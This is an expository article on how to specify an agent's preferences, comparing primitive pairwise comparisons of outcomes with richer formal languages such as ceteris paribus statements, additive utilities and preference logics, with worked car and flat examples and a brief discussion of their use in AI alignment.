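# Specifying an agent's preferences in rich formal languages instead of a few logical primitives

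## Outcomes, preference orders and the smallest vocabulary for stating them

Preference specification is the task of writing down what a person prefers in a form that a program can act on. It belongs to preference handling, a branch of computer science that takes most of its concepts from economics, decision theory and philosophical logic. The task comes up whenever a program chooses for someone, such as when a shopping site suggests a camera, an assistant books a flight, or a Mars rover selects which pictures to send home. A single fixed goal is often enough for solving a puzzle but works badly for booking a flight, because the seat the traveller asked for may be gone, and the program then needs information about what she would take instead. *Preference Handling*, an introductory tutorial by Brafman and Domshlak, therefore starts from an ordering of all possible outcomes, with more desirable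 outcomes ahead of less desirable ones.

Someone has to convey that ordering to the program. She can compare complete descriptions of what could happen, two at a time, or use a richer formal language with features such as general statements, conditions and weights. A specification in the richer language is usually shorter and closer to ordinary speech, but it is also easier to misread and often harder to compute with. We need a few definitions to say how much shorter it is and how large these drawbacks are.

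### Outcomes and attributes

An outcome is a complete description of one way things could turn out. An attribute is a feature in that description, such as a flight's airline, departure time, price or number of stops, and has a set of possible values. If the attributes are $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the set of outcomes is the Cartesian product of their value sets, which contains every combination of one value for each attribute.

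"Complete" is relative to the list of attributes. If mileage isn't on the list, two used cars that differ only in mileage count as the same outcome, and no language built on that list can express a preference between them. In their conference tutorial slides, *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences*, Brafman and Domshlak (2009) treat this as a practical problem because some camera buyers care about weight and durability and others about resolution and the lens, while any given system has one fixed set of attributes for all of them.

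The same slides contain an example small enough to write out in full. A car is a minivan or an SUV, red or white outside, and bright or dark inside. That makes eight outcomes:

| Outcome | Category | Exterior | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | minivan | red | bright |
| t2 | minivan | red | dark |
| t3 | minivan | white | bright |
| t4 | minivan | white | dark |
| t5 | SUV | red | bright |
| t6 | SUV | red | dark |
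| t7 | SUV | white | bright |
| t8 | SUV | white | dark |

### Preference orders and utility functions

A preference order is a relation between outcomes, "at least as good as", written $\succcurlyeq$. It is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $A \succcurlyeq B$ and $B \succcurlyeq C$, then $A \succcurlyeq C$). The other comparative notions are defined from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the usual definitions: $A$ is strictly better than $B$, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succcurlyeq B$ holds and $B \succcurlyeq A$ does not; the agent is indifferent between them, written $A \sim B$, when both hold. If neither holds, $A$ and $B$ are incomparable. An order is complete if it has no incomparable pairs and partial if it has some.

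Indifference differs from incomparability, although in both cases the person won't name a winner. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between t1 and t7, and the dealer then adds free servicing to t1. She prefers the improved t1 to the original, so by transitivity she must also prefer it to t7. If t1 and t7 were incomparable, this would not follow, and she might still be unable to rank them after the offer.

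Completeness is a strong and often unnecessary assumption. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a person who has to pick one of five objects and knows she likes $A$ best does not need to rank the other four.

Transitivity is more contested. The entry gives a standard counterexample with 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ will pay ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has the stamp she began with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that every preferred swap is worth some payment to her, whatever she has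 already paid. Neither example settles whether real people have transitive preferences. Transitivity is useful for specification because it lets a program infer comparisons that nobody stated.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that $A \succcurlyeq B$ exactly when $u(A) \ge u(B)$. Brafman and Domshlak call it a value function when no uncertainty is involved. Endriss (2009) points out in the lecture slides *Preference Representation* that every complete preference order over finitely many outcomes has a utility function. One way to build it is to let $u(A)$ be the number of outcomes that $A$ is at least as good as. A partial order that leaves some outcomes incomparable has no such function, because any two numbers are comparable. A single function can at most respect the order in one direction, by giving $A$ a higher number than $B$ whenever $A \succ B$.

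Utilities of this kind are ordinal. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, stress that only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 300, 7 and 1. Cardinal utilities also represent the intensity of preferences, so it makes sense to ask whether the step from $B$ to $A$ is bigger than the step from $C$ to $B$. The usual way to measure intensity is to ask for preferences between lotteries over outcomes, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

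### Two words and complete descriptions

The smallest vocabulary for stating a preference order has one term, "at least as good as", which can define both "better than" and "as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces modern preference logic to Sören Halldén's 1957 book, which added two connectives to propositional logic, "better" and "equally as good as".

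Halldén's connectives, however, join sentences. "Red is better than white" compares two sentences, each of which is true of four of the eight cars. It is a general preference statement, which compares classes of outcomes. "t1 is better than t3" is a primitive comparison, which compares two fully specified outcomes, in this case two cars. The minimal vocabulary is minimal because it has only two terms and allows only fully specified outcomes on either side of them.

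A richer language lifts the restriction and adds further devices. A car buyer could then state

- a general preference: minivans over SUVs;
- a condition: in an SUV, white over red;
- a priority: the category matters more than the colour;
- a weight: a minivan is worth 8 points and a dark interior 3;
- a requirement about time: always have the car serviced before a long trip.

Everyone agrees on what primitive comparisons mean. Brafman and Domshlak find ambiguity in preference statements that generalise, but not in those where both sides are completely specified. However, each primitive comparison conveys very little. "t1 is better than t5" covers one pair of cars, while "I prefer minivans to SUVs" covers at least four, and as many as sixteen if the buyer means that any minivan is preferable to any SUV.

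A less obvious weakness is that a list of primitive comparisons can mark a pair as incomparable only by leaving it out, and people leave pairs out for other reasons. The encyclopedia entry on preferences distinguishes gaps that reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that it could close in several ways, and gaps that it can't close because the person has no common basis for comparing the alternatives (its example is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda). If the list has no comparison between t2 and t7, a program can't determine which kind of gap this is, or whether the buyer just stopped entering comparisons.

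### Counting the comparisons

A strict ranking of eight cars is manageable to state because it takes only seven statements, one for each neighbouring pair from best to worst. A program can infer the other 21 of the 28 pairs by transitivity. Working out the ranking takes more effort than stating it. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ possible strict rankings, so a buyer who answers questions of the form "which of these two do you prefer?" may need at least 16 answers to identify hers.

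The number of statements grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With $n$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^n$ outcomes, and a strict ranking takes $2^n - 1$ comparisons between neighbouring outcomes. A car or a flat can easily have 20 such attributes, which would require 1,048,575 statements, or about four months of nonstop typing at ten seconds each. If the specification records every pair separately instead of using transitivity, it can need up to $2^n \cdot 2^n$ entries, according to Endriss.

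Endriss's other examples come from collective decisions. Ten indivisible goods can go to five agents in $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ ways, because each good has five possible owners. An agent who cares only about her own share still has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bundles to consider. Utility tables are no better than lists of comparisons. If an agent values each of the ten goods at one point, and nothing else, her table still needs 1,023 entries, not counting the empty bundle.

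In his committee example, ten candidates yield 120 possible committees of three, and those committees have $120! \approx 6.7 \times 10^{198}$ possible strict rankings. Any one of these rankings can be stated with 119 comparisons, but a language that can express all of them must use about 660 bits for some, because there are too few shorter strings to give each ranking its own. Listing the 120 committees in order of preference, at seven bits each, takes 840 bits. So for an arbitrary ranking with no pattern, the plain list is not far from the shortest specification that any language could offer.

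Richer languages can shorten only the rankings that have a pattern, so their usefulness depends on people's preferences mostly having one. Brafman and Domshlak explicitly assume that preferences show a good deal of regularity across attributes, for instance that a person who prefers blue cars to red ones does so whatever the brand. They call this preferential independence, meaning that the preference over one set of attributes stays the same whatever fixed values the remaining attributes take.

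Even if the buyer ranks only the cars on sale instead of all conceivable cars, there can still be too many to rank. Brafman and Domshlak counted 2,707 digital cameras on one shopping site in May 2007, far fewer than the combinations of camera attributes but still far more than anyone will compare by hand. The buyer also often doesn't know in advance what is available. If she sends an agent to look, she has to state her preferences before either of them has seen the options.

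### Model, language, interpretation, query, algorithm

When discussing "preferences", it is easy to confuse what a person prefers, what she wrote down, and how the program interpreted it. Brafman and Domshlak separate these with a five-part scheme.

- The model is the mathematical structure that stands for the person's preferences, normally an ordering of the outcomes.
- The language is the collection of statements she can use to describe a model without writing it out.
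- The interpretation is a function that takes a set of statements to a model, and so fixes what the statements mean.
- A query is a question about the model: which car is best, which is best among those in stock, whether t1 beats t6.
- An algorithm computes the answer to a query.

They later add a sixth part, the representation, which is the data structure the algorithms run on. It can be the person's own statements or something the program has compiled from them.

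With a full list of primitive comparisons, most of the scheme is unnecessary, because the language is the model itself written out and needs no interpretation. Utility functions need a small interpretive step, from "$u$(t1) is larger than $u$(t3)" to "t1 is better than t3". Interpretation matters much more for general statements, because the same words can be mapped to very different orderings, and two programs that accept identical input may recommend different cars. The choice of language depends on what sort of ordering the designer expects people to have, and the algorithms depend on the language.

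### Expressive power and succinctness

Comparisons of preference languages often use two measures, expressive power and succinctness. Expressive power is the range of preference orders or utility functions that a language can state, however long the expressions. Succinctness is how short its expressions are compared with another language's expressions for the same preferences, and is formally defined by how fast the gap in length may grow with the size of the problem.

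Primitive comparisons can state any preference order over finitely many outcomes, since one can list every pair that stands in the relation. A richer language can state the same orders more briefly and conveniently. It can add expressive power only for preferences that are more than an order over a finite set, namely intensities, which no list of "better than" statements captures, and preferences about behaviour that goes on without a fixed end.

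Some convenient languages have less expressive power than the plain list. An additive utility function assigns a number to each attribute value and adds up the numbers for the values in an outcome. For $n$ yes-or-no attributes it needs $2n$ numbers, while a table needs $2^n$. When $n$ is 20, that is 40 numbers instead of 1,048,576. The best outcome is also trivial to find, by choosing the best value of each attribute separately. But an additive function can't express a preference about one attribute that depends on the value of another. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, someone who states her preferences this way and likes milk in her coffee must also like it in her tea.

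The eight cars show the same problem. Suppose a buyer prefers red minivans to white ones but white SUVs to red ones. In an additive function, her taste in minivans requires a higher number for red than for white, and her taste in SUVs requires the opposite, so no assignment of numbers works. The solution is to use one table with four entries for category and exterior together, and a separate table with two entries for the interior. Sums of tables like these, which may overlap, can express any utility function, in the worst case by putting all the attributes into one table. A program can still compare two given cars easily by adding up the entries for each, but finding the best outcome gets harder because it can no longer choose the value of each attribute separately.

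## Deciding whether a richer vocabulary is worth having

A list of primitive comparisons can state any preference order over finitely many outcomes, so a designer usually needs a reason other than expressive power to want a richer vocabulary. Preference logicians have instead mostly taken one or two comparative relations as basic and defined the other value words from them, which leaves fewer basic terms to argue about.

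### How far a few primitives go

The usual starting point is "at least as good as", which can be used to define "better than", "as good as" and "best". An outcome is best when it is at least as good as all the others. "Good" is harder to define because it applies to one thing at a time. Under one well-known definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brogan in 1919, a state of affairs $p$ is good if it is better than its negation, $p \succ \neg p$, and bad if its negation is better. "A sunroof is good" then means having a sunroof is better than not having one.

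A word defined this way, such as "good" defined as "better than its negation", adds no expressive power, because a reader can replace it with its definition without changing how the specification ranks outcomes. The designer has only one relation to interpret, and the axioms stay few. Halldén's Theory A, the first of his two systems, adds eight postulates to propositional logic, and von Wright's 1963 logic of preference has five principles. Dirk van Dalen's weakest system, from 1974, has only two, that nothing is better than itself and that "better" is transitive.

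Von Wright's principles also provide a mechanical test of whether one preference follows from others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through in symbols in its entry on preference logic. Suppose a flat-hunter prefers having a balcony to not having one, and prefers quiet to street noise. To test whether she therefore prefers a balcony to street noise, the procedure compares a quiet flat with a balcony to a noisy flat without one. It splits each premise by the feature the premise doesn't mention: she prefers a balcony whether the flat is noisy or quiet, and she prefers quiet whether or not the flat has a balcony. So she prefers a quiet flat with a balcony to a noisy flat with a balcony, and prefers that to a noisy flat without one. By transitivity, she prefers a balcony to street noise.

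Some of the definitions need care. Halldén's second system, Theory B, counts $p$ and $q$ as equally good when neither is better. On that definition no pair is incomparable, so a car buyer who can't choose between t1 and t7 is classed as indifferent. If the dealer then adds free servicing to t1, a program using Theory B will infer that she now prefers it to t7, which may be false. The stricter Theory A counts two things as equally good only if whatever is better than one is also better than the other, and likewise for whatever is worse. If the improved t1 is better than t1 but not better than t7, Theory A does not count t1 and t7 as equally good.

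"Good" is harder to define. Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, came to think that defining goodness by betterness alone conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions about value. He held that a more satisfying definition also needs a state without any value, with which to compare all the others. Similarly, Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa had defined a good state in 1966 as one that is better than some indifferent state. Their definition and Brogan's don't always agree, so a designer who uses the word "good" still has to choose between them. Starting from comparison is convenient but not logically required, because "better" can also be defined from "good". Johan van Benthem suggested in 1982 that $x$ is better than $y$ when $x$ is good in a choice between the two and $y$ is not.

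A larger difficulty is that the logicians' relations usually hold between sentences. Hansson (2009), in *Monadic Value Predicates*, observes that people call particular states of affairs good more often than they call complete alternatives good, and the same seems true of "better". But when a relation compares sentences, even a principle that looks like common sense can fail. Theory A and von Wright's logic both include "expansion", which treats "$p$ is better than $q$" as a comparison of "$p$ without $q$" with "$q$ without $p$". Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, recall a case of Hansson's in which $p$ is "I work hard and earn a lot of money" and $q$ is "I work hard". Since $p$ without $q$ is impossible, expansion turns a natural preference into a comparison with a contradiction. Hansson repairs this by dropping the "without"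 clause whenever it produces a contradiction.

A small vocabulary can therefore still leave a lot to interpret. Halldén considered fourteen postulates that one might add to Theory A, and logicians still disagree about many such principles. The meaning of "better" is settled only when it compares two complete outcomes, and there are too many of those to list.

The definability argument also applies too broadly to be much use. If the set of outcomes is finite, even "minivans over SUVs" can be defined as a conjunction of primitive comparisons. If each vehicle has 20 yes-or-no attributes, one of which is whether it is a minivan or an SUV, and the other 19 are held equal in each comparison, the conjunction has 524,288 comparisons. The argument shows that a buyer could do without the general statement if she had unlimited time to state them all.

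### Convenience, and preferences that arrive piece by piece

Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, instead judge a formal language by how convenient it is for the people who supply the information and how efficient it is for the program that reasons with it. Convenience mostly means staying close to how people already talk, and people talk in comparisons between classes. For example, a knitwear manufacturer who knows that Danes are taller than Sicilians can ship more large sizes to Denmark, even though some Sicilians are taller than some Danes. Doyle and Wellman think convenience and efficiency sometimes go together, because speakers favour short statements from which the important conclusions follow directly.

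Doyle and Wellman add a requirement that the logicians' axioms don't address. People state their preferences incrementally, so a language has to leave room for later statements. Suppose someone says that high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones, and that short hours are better than long hours. A program might take each statement to cover every pair of jobs. Then a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours because of the pay, and the reverse holds because of the hours, so the program concludes that the two are equally good. If the speaker then adds that she prefers the high-paying job, she contradicts what the program has already inferred. Doyle and Wellman instead apply each statement only to jobs that are otherwise equal, which leaves these two jobs unranked until she says which she prefers.

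This solution can leave too much open. Suppose a flat-hunter prefers large flats to small ones and central flats to suburban ones, and the only two kinds on the market are large central flats and small suburban ones. She surely prefers the large central flats, but the two kinds differ in both respects, so neither of her statements applies and the program cannot rank them. Doyle and Wellman, whose own example uses height and weight, advise including enough outcomes, "real or fictitious", for the ranking to follow by transitivity. Here a small central flat would be enough, whether or not one exists, because she prefers a large central flat to it and prefers it to a small suburban one.

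Bienvenu and colleagues trace the two standards to two research communities that had little contact with each other. Preference logics come mainly from philosophers, who care about axioms and what preference is. Preference languages come mainly from AI researchers, who care about getting preferences from people, storing them compactly and computing with them. Bienvenu and colleagues think logicians could take algorithms and results about computational difficulty from AI researchers, while language designers could get firmer foundations and some extra expressive power from logicians.

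Their own paper shows how the two standards can be compatible. It defines a logic whose basic statement is that outcomes satisfying $\alpha$ are better than outcomes satisfying $\beta$, provided that the two agree on a listed set of formulas $F$. Several well-known AI languages, including conditional preference networks and ranked goals, are special cases of this logic. It still rests on a single relation, an ordering of the outcomes. A designer can therefore keep the logician's small basis for the model and give the user a much larger vocabulary for describing it.

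In such an arrangement, the small basis lets the designer check whether the larger vocabulary behaves sensibly. For instance, planning programs often split a goal into subgoals. Doyle and Wellman define a goal as a proposition that is at least as good as its negation, other things being equal, and show that part of a goal can fail to be a goal itself. In their example, having both $p$ and $q$ is best, having neither comes next, and having only one of them is worst. A skier might rank a pair of skis this way, since one ski is just something to carry. Getting the pair is then a goal but getting the left ski is not, so a program that treats the left ski as a subgoal has changed her preferences.

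### Aethelred's retirement

Researchers in qualitative decision theory try to reason about choices from the partial, general information that people volunteer. In one example from the field, a man called Aethelred goes to see a financial planner. He feels restless at work and would rather retire early, though nobody will force him to. He has become more timid about financial risk with age, and he worries about his health. He reduces all this to one sentence: "I want to retire at age 60."

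The planner describes some scenarios that would achieve this, and Aethelred dislikes all of them. She asks why he chose 60, and he finds that he has no compelling reason, while his reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much better. She tells him that a large proportion of early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. He puts the question off for at least five years and resolves to get more out of his work in the meantime.

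His opening sentence isn't a preference order, since it doesn't rank retiring at 61 against retiring at 60 with less money, or compare any other options. A program that took it as a fixed goal would do worse, because it would consider only plans that have him retired at 60. A long questionnaire of primitive comparisons between complete retirement plans would at least be accurate if he could answer it, but he doesn't yet know the answers. He and the planner make progress by discussing generalities and reasons, not particular utilities.

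A richer language could record most of what he brought to the meeting: earlier retirement is better than later, other things being equal; security matters more than it used to; health is a reason to stop. The planner could also revise the result, because each statement is separate and has an identifiable source. But she learned that "60" was arbitrary only by asking, and she would have had to ask whatever language the specification used. The example supports using general statements in the conversation, but it is weaker evidence that a program could do without the conversation.

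General statements also help when the options are new. When someone moves to a new town, her agent can't reuse a list of comparisons between the shops in the old one. But if she has told it that she prefers a short drive to low prices, it has some idea where to buy her groceries on the first day.

### What to ask of a language

Brafman and Domshlak say that an "ultimate" language should rest on information that people find easy to think about, have a common-sense meaning, specify natural orderings compactly, and allow efficient reasoning. They judge efficiency by the query as well as the language, because the same language can make it quick to find the best outcome but slow to decide between two given outcomes.

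Writers on AI safety who have taken up these tools also ask for compactness and speed, and they add two requirements. The language should cope with inconsistent preferences, and it should rank the options much as the user would if she could compare every pair. The stamp collector in the money-pump argument shows why inconsistency is a problem, because no assignment of numbers to her three stamps can agree with her preferences. The second requirement is difficult to test, because the user can't supply her full ranking. Brafman and Domshlak's demand for ease is partly a substitute for such a test. If the statements are easy to think about and mean what the user expects, the resulting order is more likely to be hers.

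Part of the interest in preference languages among AI safety researchers came from coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer and better. Its advocates need a way to write down preferences that are incomplete and inconsistent, and the languages developed in AI looked like better tools for this than anything in economics. One critic called this kind of work clearly useless, arguing that only an accurate and technically precise understanding of human preference would do, and that less precise work would not lead to one. A milder view is that an imperfect utility function, open to later improvement, might be worth having if circumstances forced an early launch.

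The critic's complaint seems to confuse a statement's precision with its accuracy. A preference language can specify exactly which outcomes a statement ranks, and the statement can still be false of the person. Neither a better language nor a return to primitive comparisons fixes that, since primitive comparisons can be just as false. So the complaint is a good reason not to mistake a language for a theory of what people want. It matters more for coherent extrapolated volition than for a shopping agent, whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

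### What the richer statements cost

Brafman and Domshlak are candid that neither of their main candidates meets all the demands. Statements in a preference logic are flexible and easy to think about, but they lack a single common-sense meaning, and comparing outcomes is generally hard unless the designer restricts the language. Numerical value functions have a clear meaning and are easy to compute with, but people find them hard to supply. Brafman and Domshlak say flatly that sums of overlapping tables are not for lay users. Adding primitive comparisons gives three options:

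| | Easy for a person to supply? | One agreed meaning? | Easy to compare two outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive comparisons | A few are, the whole list is not | Yes | Yes, once the list exists |
| General statements | Yes | No | Often not |
| Numerical value function | No | Yes | Yes |

The lack of an agreed meaning is probably the most serious problem in the table. "Minivans over SUVs" may cover four pairs of cars or all sixteen. This is a good reason to choose one reading and tell the user which it is, but a weak reason to prefer primitive comparisons. The user still has general preferences, and somebody has to turn them into a list of comparisons. If she does it herself, she has to settle the same ambiguity thousands of times, probably inconsistently.

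A designer can control how much computation a preference language requires by limiting what it can express. Bienvenu and colleagues deliberately made their logic much less general than the modal logic by van Benthem, Girard and Roy that inspired it, because the full expressive power would have made reasoning harder. They believe the restricted logic is enough for most practical situations, but they don't present this as a finding. A designer who knows which queries the program must answer can often restrict the language further without the user noticing.

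People can also express preferences as statements while programs calculate with numbers, an approach Brafman and Domshlak call compilation. The program treats the entries of a value function as unknowns, turns the user's statements into linear inequalities between them, and picks any solution. Suppose the car buyer says that, other things being equal, she prefers minivans to SUVs, red minivans to white ones, white SUVs to red ones, and dark interiors to bright ones. The numbers in one of Brafman and Domshlak's examples happen to fit most of these statements. A minivan gets 20 and an SUV 5; a red minivan or a white SUV gets another 20, and a white minivan or a red SUV another 17. If a dark interior gets 6 and a bright one 5, all her statements hold.

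The program can now compare any two cars by adding three numbers, including cars the buyer never ranked. A red minivan with a bright interior scores 45 and a white minivan with a dark interior scores 43, so the program recommends the red one. But the buyer's statements don't imply a preference between them. If the solver had assigned 10 to a dark interior, which satisfies her statements equally well, the white minivan would have won 47 to 45. Compiling her statements into numbers makes comparisons fast, but some recommendations depend on the solver's arbitrary choices. To avoid presenting these as the buyer's preferences, the program could keep her original statements and check whether each recommendation follows from them.

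Brafman and Domshlak list further drawbacks of compiling from a fixed structure: the language is usually restrictive, the result depends heavily on the choice of attributes, and the system must make rigid assumptions about what statements mean. Those assumptions make it harder to satisfy a varied set of statements at once.

### The objection that preferences are too thin

A more radical objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to specify in any language. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise it against common practice in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys that one option is better than another but not why. People deliberate using "thick" concepts, such as beauty, humour, health or honesty, which describe and evaluate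 at the same time. On this view, people construct their preferences from such values as needed, and a system that knows only the preferences will often generalise wrongly to new options.

The argument for a richer vocabulary is strongest when the alternative is a minimal one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject representing human preferences as a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe. They grant that the list would be highly expressive, but say it would be extremely wasteful of space and give little or no guidance in a new situation. They are almost as critical of the usual numerical alternative, a reward function that adds up a score for each moment. Such a function can't easily express a preference about a whole course of action, such as keeping a promise, unless someone builds the relevant history into the description of each state. A single number also makes every pair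 of options comparable, but a person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. The paper's example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom.

The paper mostly favours richer preference languages as remedies: temporal logics for preferences that extend over time, and conditional preference networks or interval-valued utilities for incomplete preferences. But it warns that every representation involves trade-offs between expressive power, structure and ease of computation, and that reward and utility functions are useful in large part because they are compact.

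The objection to thinness still applies to the attributes in richer languages. A conditional preference network can represent that an honest answer is better than a flattering one when someone's health is at stake, but its attributes are only names, and it contains no account of what makes an answer honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can't read off such concepts as simple features. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, involves estimating what the other person is trying to do and then whether the action got them closer to it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: separate procedures evaluate the options by each value, another combines the evaluations where possible, and a last one chooses. A preference language could be used for the second stage, but the first needs something else, perhaps with help from language models, which seem to learn much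 of the meaning of evaluative words from text.

Preference logic has made some progress on reasons by itself. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein's 2012 logic gives each reason its own utility scale, so a specification can record that installing a fire alarm is better for safety and worse for cost. Unlike a bare preference for "alarm over no alarm", this would let a program reconsider when the price falls, but the logic still takes the safety scale as given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour richer languages over lists and single numbers, but deny that any preference language is sufficient for stating human values. Their paper is conceptual and covers a wide range of arguments briefly, so how much a system would gain from modelling evaluation separately remains an open empirical question.

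### When primitive comparisons are enough

Brafman and Domshlak give two situations in which specifying preferences is easy. One is a very small set of options. In their example, a visitor choosing where to sleep ranks three named hotels in order and puts a bench on the waterfront last. The other is a single objective with a natural order, such as cost or quality, where a rule like "cheaper is better" ranks any number of options. Specifying preferences is harder when someone wants both low cost and high quality, because the two scales rank most of the interesting options differently.

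The set of options has to be quite small for a person to rank it directly. Brafman and Domshlak think that people would find even twenty or so used cars hard to choose from and annoying to rank for an agent. Individual comparisons can also be hard, even when their meaning is clear. Their example is a choice between a four-star hotel near a beach in Cuba, with a health club and breakfast, and a five-star hotel in the centre of Barcelona with four swimming pools. Answering several questions like that would exhaust most people.

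A reasonable rule is to write out the comparisons if the options are all known in advance and number perhaps a dozen at most, or to state the scale if one scale settles every comparison. A richer language is worth having when there are too many options to look at, when several attributes conflict, or when nobody knows yet what will be available. Brafman and Domshlak's used-car search has all three features. The buyer doesn't know, for example, whether a low-mileage Ferrari for under $5,000 exists. A richer language is also worth having when preferences will keep arriving or changing, as Aethelred's did.

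A richer vocabulary doesn't help a buyer whose preferences have no pattern. If her general statements have nearly as many exceptions as instances, a list of primitive comparisons is just as short and much clearer. More often, she has a few general preferences and one or two cars that are exceptions. A language that accepts both general statements and primitive comparisons lets her state her preferences about those cars directly.

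## Fixing what a general preference statement means

The car buyer's statement "I prefer minivans to SUVs" has two readings. If she means that she prefers any minivan to any SUV, the statement ranks 16 pairs of the eight cars, including t3 (a white minivan, bright inside) over t6 (a red SUV, dark inside). If she means that she prefers a minivan to an SUV that matches it in every other respect, it ranks only four pairs: t1 over t5, t2 over t6, t3 over t7 and t4 over t8. Even a perfect parse of her sentence would leave both readings open because, as Brafman and Domshlak remark, this kind of ambiguity is not a matter of syntax.

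### Every minivan against every SUV

The 16-pair reading is the easiest to define, but it fails when the buyer adds "I prefer red to white". Under this reading, her first statement ranks the white minivan t3 above the red SUV t5, and her second ranks them the other way. The two statements also conflict on t3 and t6, t4 and t5, and t4 and t6. No ranking satisfies both statements, although many people could sincerely make both.

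The four-pair reading produces no conflict. "Red to white" adds t1 over t3, t2 over t4, t5 over t7 and t6 over t8, and transitivity then gives t1 over t7 and t2 over t8. This brings the total to ten ranked pairs out of 28. White minivans and red SUVs stay unranked relative to each other, which seems right, because she hasn't indicated whether category or colour matters more to her.

These aren't the only candidates. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, list eight ways to turn a ranking of outcomes into a comparison of classes. Each combines "every" or "some" on one side with "every" or "some" on the other, in a strict and a weak version. If the buyer's ranking is complete, the strict versions come to this:

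| Reading of "minivans over SUVs" | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Every minivan beats every SUV | The worst minivan beats the best SUV |
| For every SUV there is a better minivan | The best minivan beats the best SUV |
| Some minivan beats every SUV | The best minivan beats the best SUV |
| Some minivan beats some SUV | The best minivan beats the worst SUV |

Comparing the best minivan with the best SUV makes sense if the buyer is choosing between a minivan showroom and an SUV showroom and will pick the car herself. If somebody else will pick it, she should also care about the worst cars. A 2021 definition by Shi and Sun, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic, requires the preferred class to do at least as well in both comparisons, best with best and worst with worst. Neither approach helps the agent much with two particular cars, because a statement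 like "the best minivan beats the best SUV" doesn't identify either car.

The encyclopedia also gives a reading on which no SUV beats any minivan. The buyer can state both her preferences this way without contradiction, since t3 and t5 may be incomparable. However, an order that ranks no cars would also satisfy her statements.

### Why the weak version leaves only three grades

A designer might try to keep the 16-pair reading by weakening "better" to "at least as good". The contradiction over t3 and t5 then becomes a tie, but Doyle and Wellman show that almost everything else ends up tied too.

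Their theorem is about a list of desirable features. For each feature, every outcome that has it is at least as good as every outcome that lacks it. For any two of the features, some outcome has the first without the second, and some outcome has the second without the first. It follows that

- an outcome with all the features is at least as good as any outcome that lacks one;
- an outcome with at least one of the features is at least as good as any outcome with none;
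- all outcomes that have some of the features and lack others are equally good.

There is a top grade, a bottom grade and one grade for everything in between. The example of pay and working hours is a case of this general result.

*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) gives a short proof. If $A$ has every feature and $B$ lacks one of them, then $A \succcurlyeq B$ because of the feature that $B$ lacks. The second part works the same way. For the third, let $A$ be a well-paid job with long hours and $B$ a badly paid job with short hours. They tie because $A$ has better pay and $B$ has better hours. Another well-paid job with long hours, $A'$, ties with $B$ for the same reasons, so by transitivity it also ties with $A$, even though $A$ and $A'$ may differ in every other way, including location.

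This last step can make the agent infer that the buyer is indifferent to something she hasn't mentioned. Under the weak version of "minivans over SUVs" and "red over white", the white minivans t3 and t4 both tie with the red SUV t5, so they tie with each other. They differ only in their interiors, which the buyer hasn't mentioned. If she later says she prefers dark interiors, the agent will already have concluded that she doesn't care about them in a white minivan. The question is still open for red minivans, because the theorem forces ties only in the middle grade.

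The middle grade also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten independent yes-or-no features, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations tie in the middle grade, so an outcome with nine of the features counts as no better than an outcome with one.

### Other things being equal

In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square table that did not differ significantly in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that any round table would be better whatever its other properties. Philosophers and economists call this a preference *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal".

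Doyle and Wellman define it for any two propositions $p$ and $q$, where a proposition is a set of outcomes, such as the set of all minivans. They write $p \ge q$, "$p$ over $q$", when $A \succcurlyeq B$ for every pair of outcomes $A$ and $B$ that meets three conditions:

1. $A$ satisfies $p$ but not $q$.
2. $B$ satisfies $q$ but not $p$.
3. $A$ and $B$ are equivalent in the context of the two propositions "$p$ without $q$" and "$q$ without $p$".

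The first two conditions remove the overlap. If both outcomes satisfied $p$, the only relevant difference between them would be whether they satisfied $q$, so comparing them wouldn't compare $p$ with $q$. The conditions also mean that $p \ge q$ implies $\neg q \ge \neg p$. For example, a flat-hunter who prefers a balcony to a garden also prefers lacking a garden to lacking a balcony, because both statements compare the same pairs of flats.

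The strict version, $p > q$, holds when $p \ge q$ holds and $q \ge p$ does not. "Minivans over SUVs" is therefore strictly true even if the minivan is better in only one of the four matching pairs and ties in the other three. A designer who wants the minivan to be better in all four has to require strict preference in each pair.

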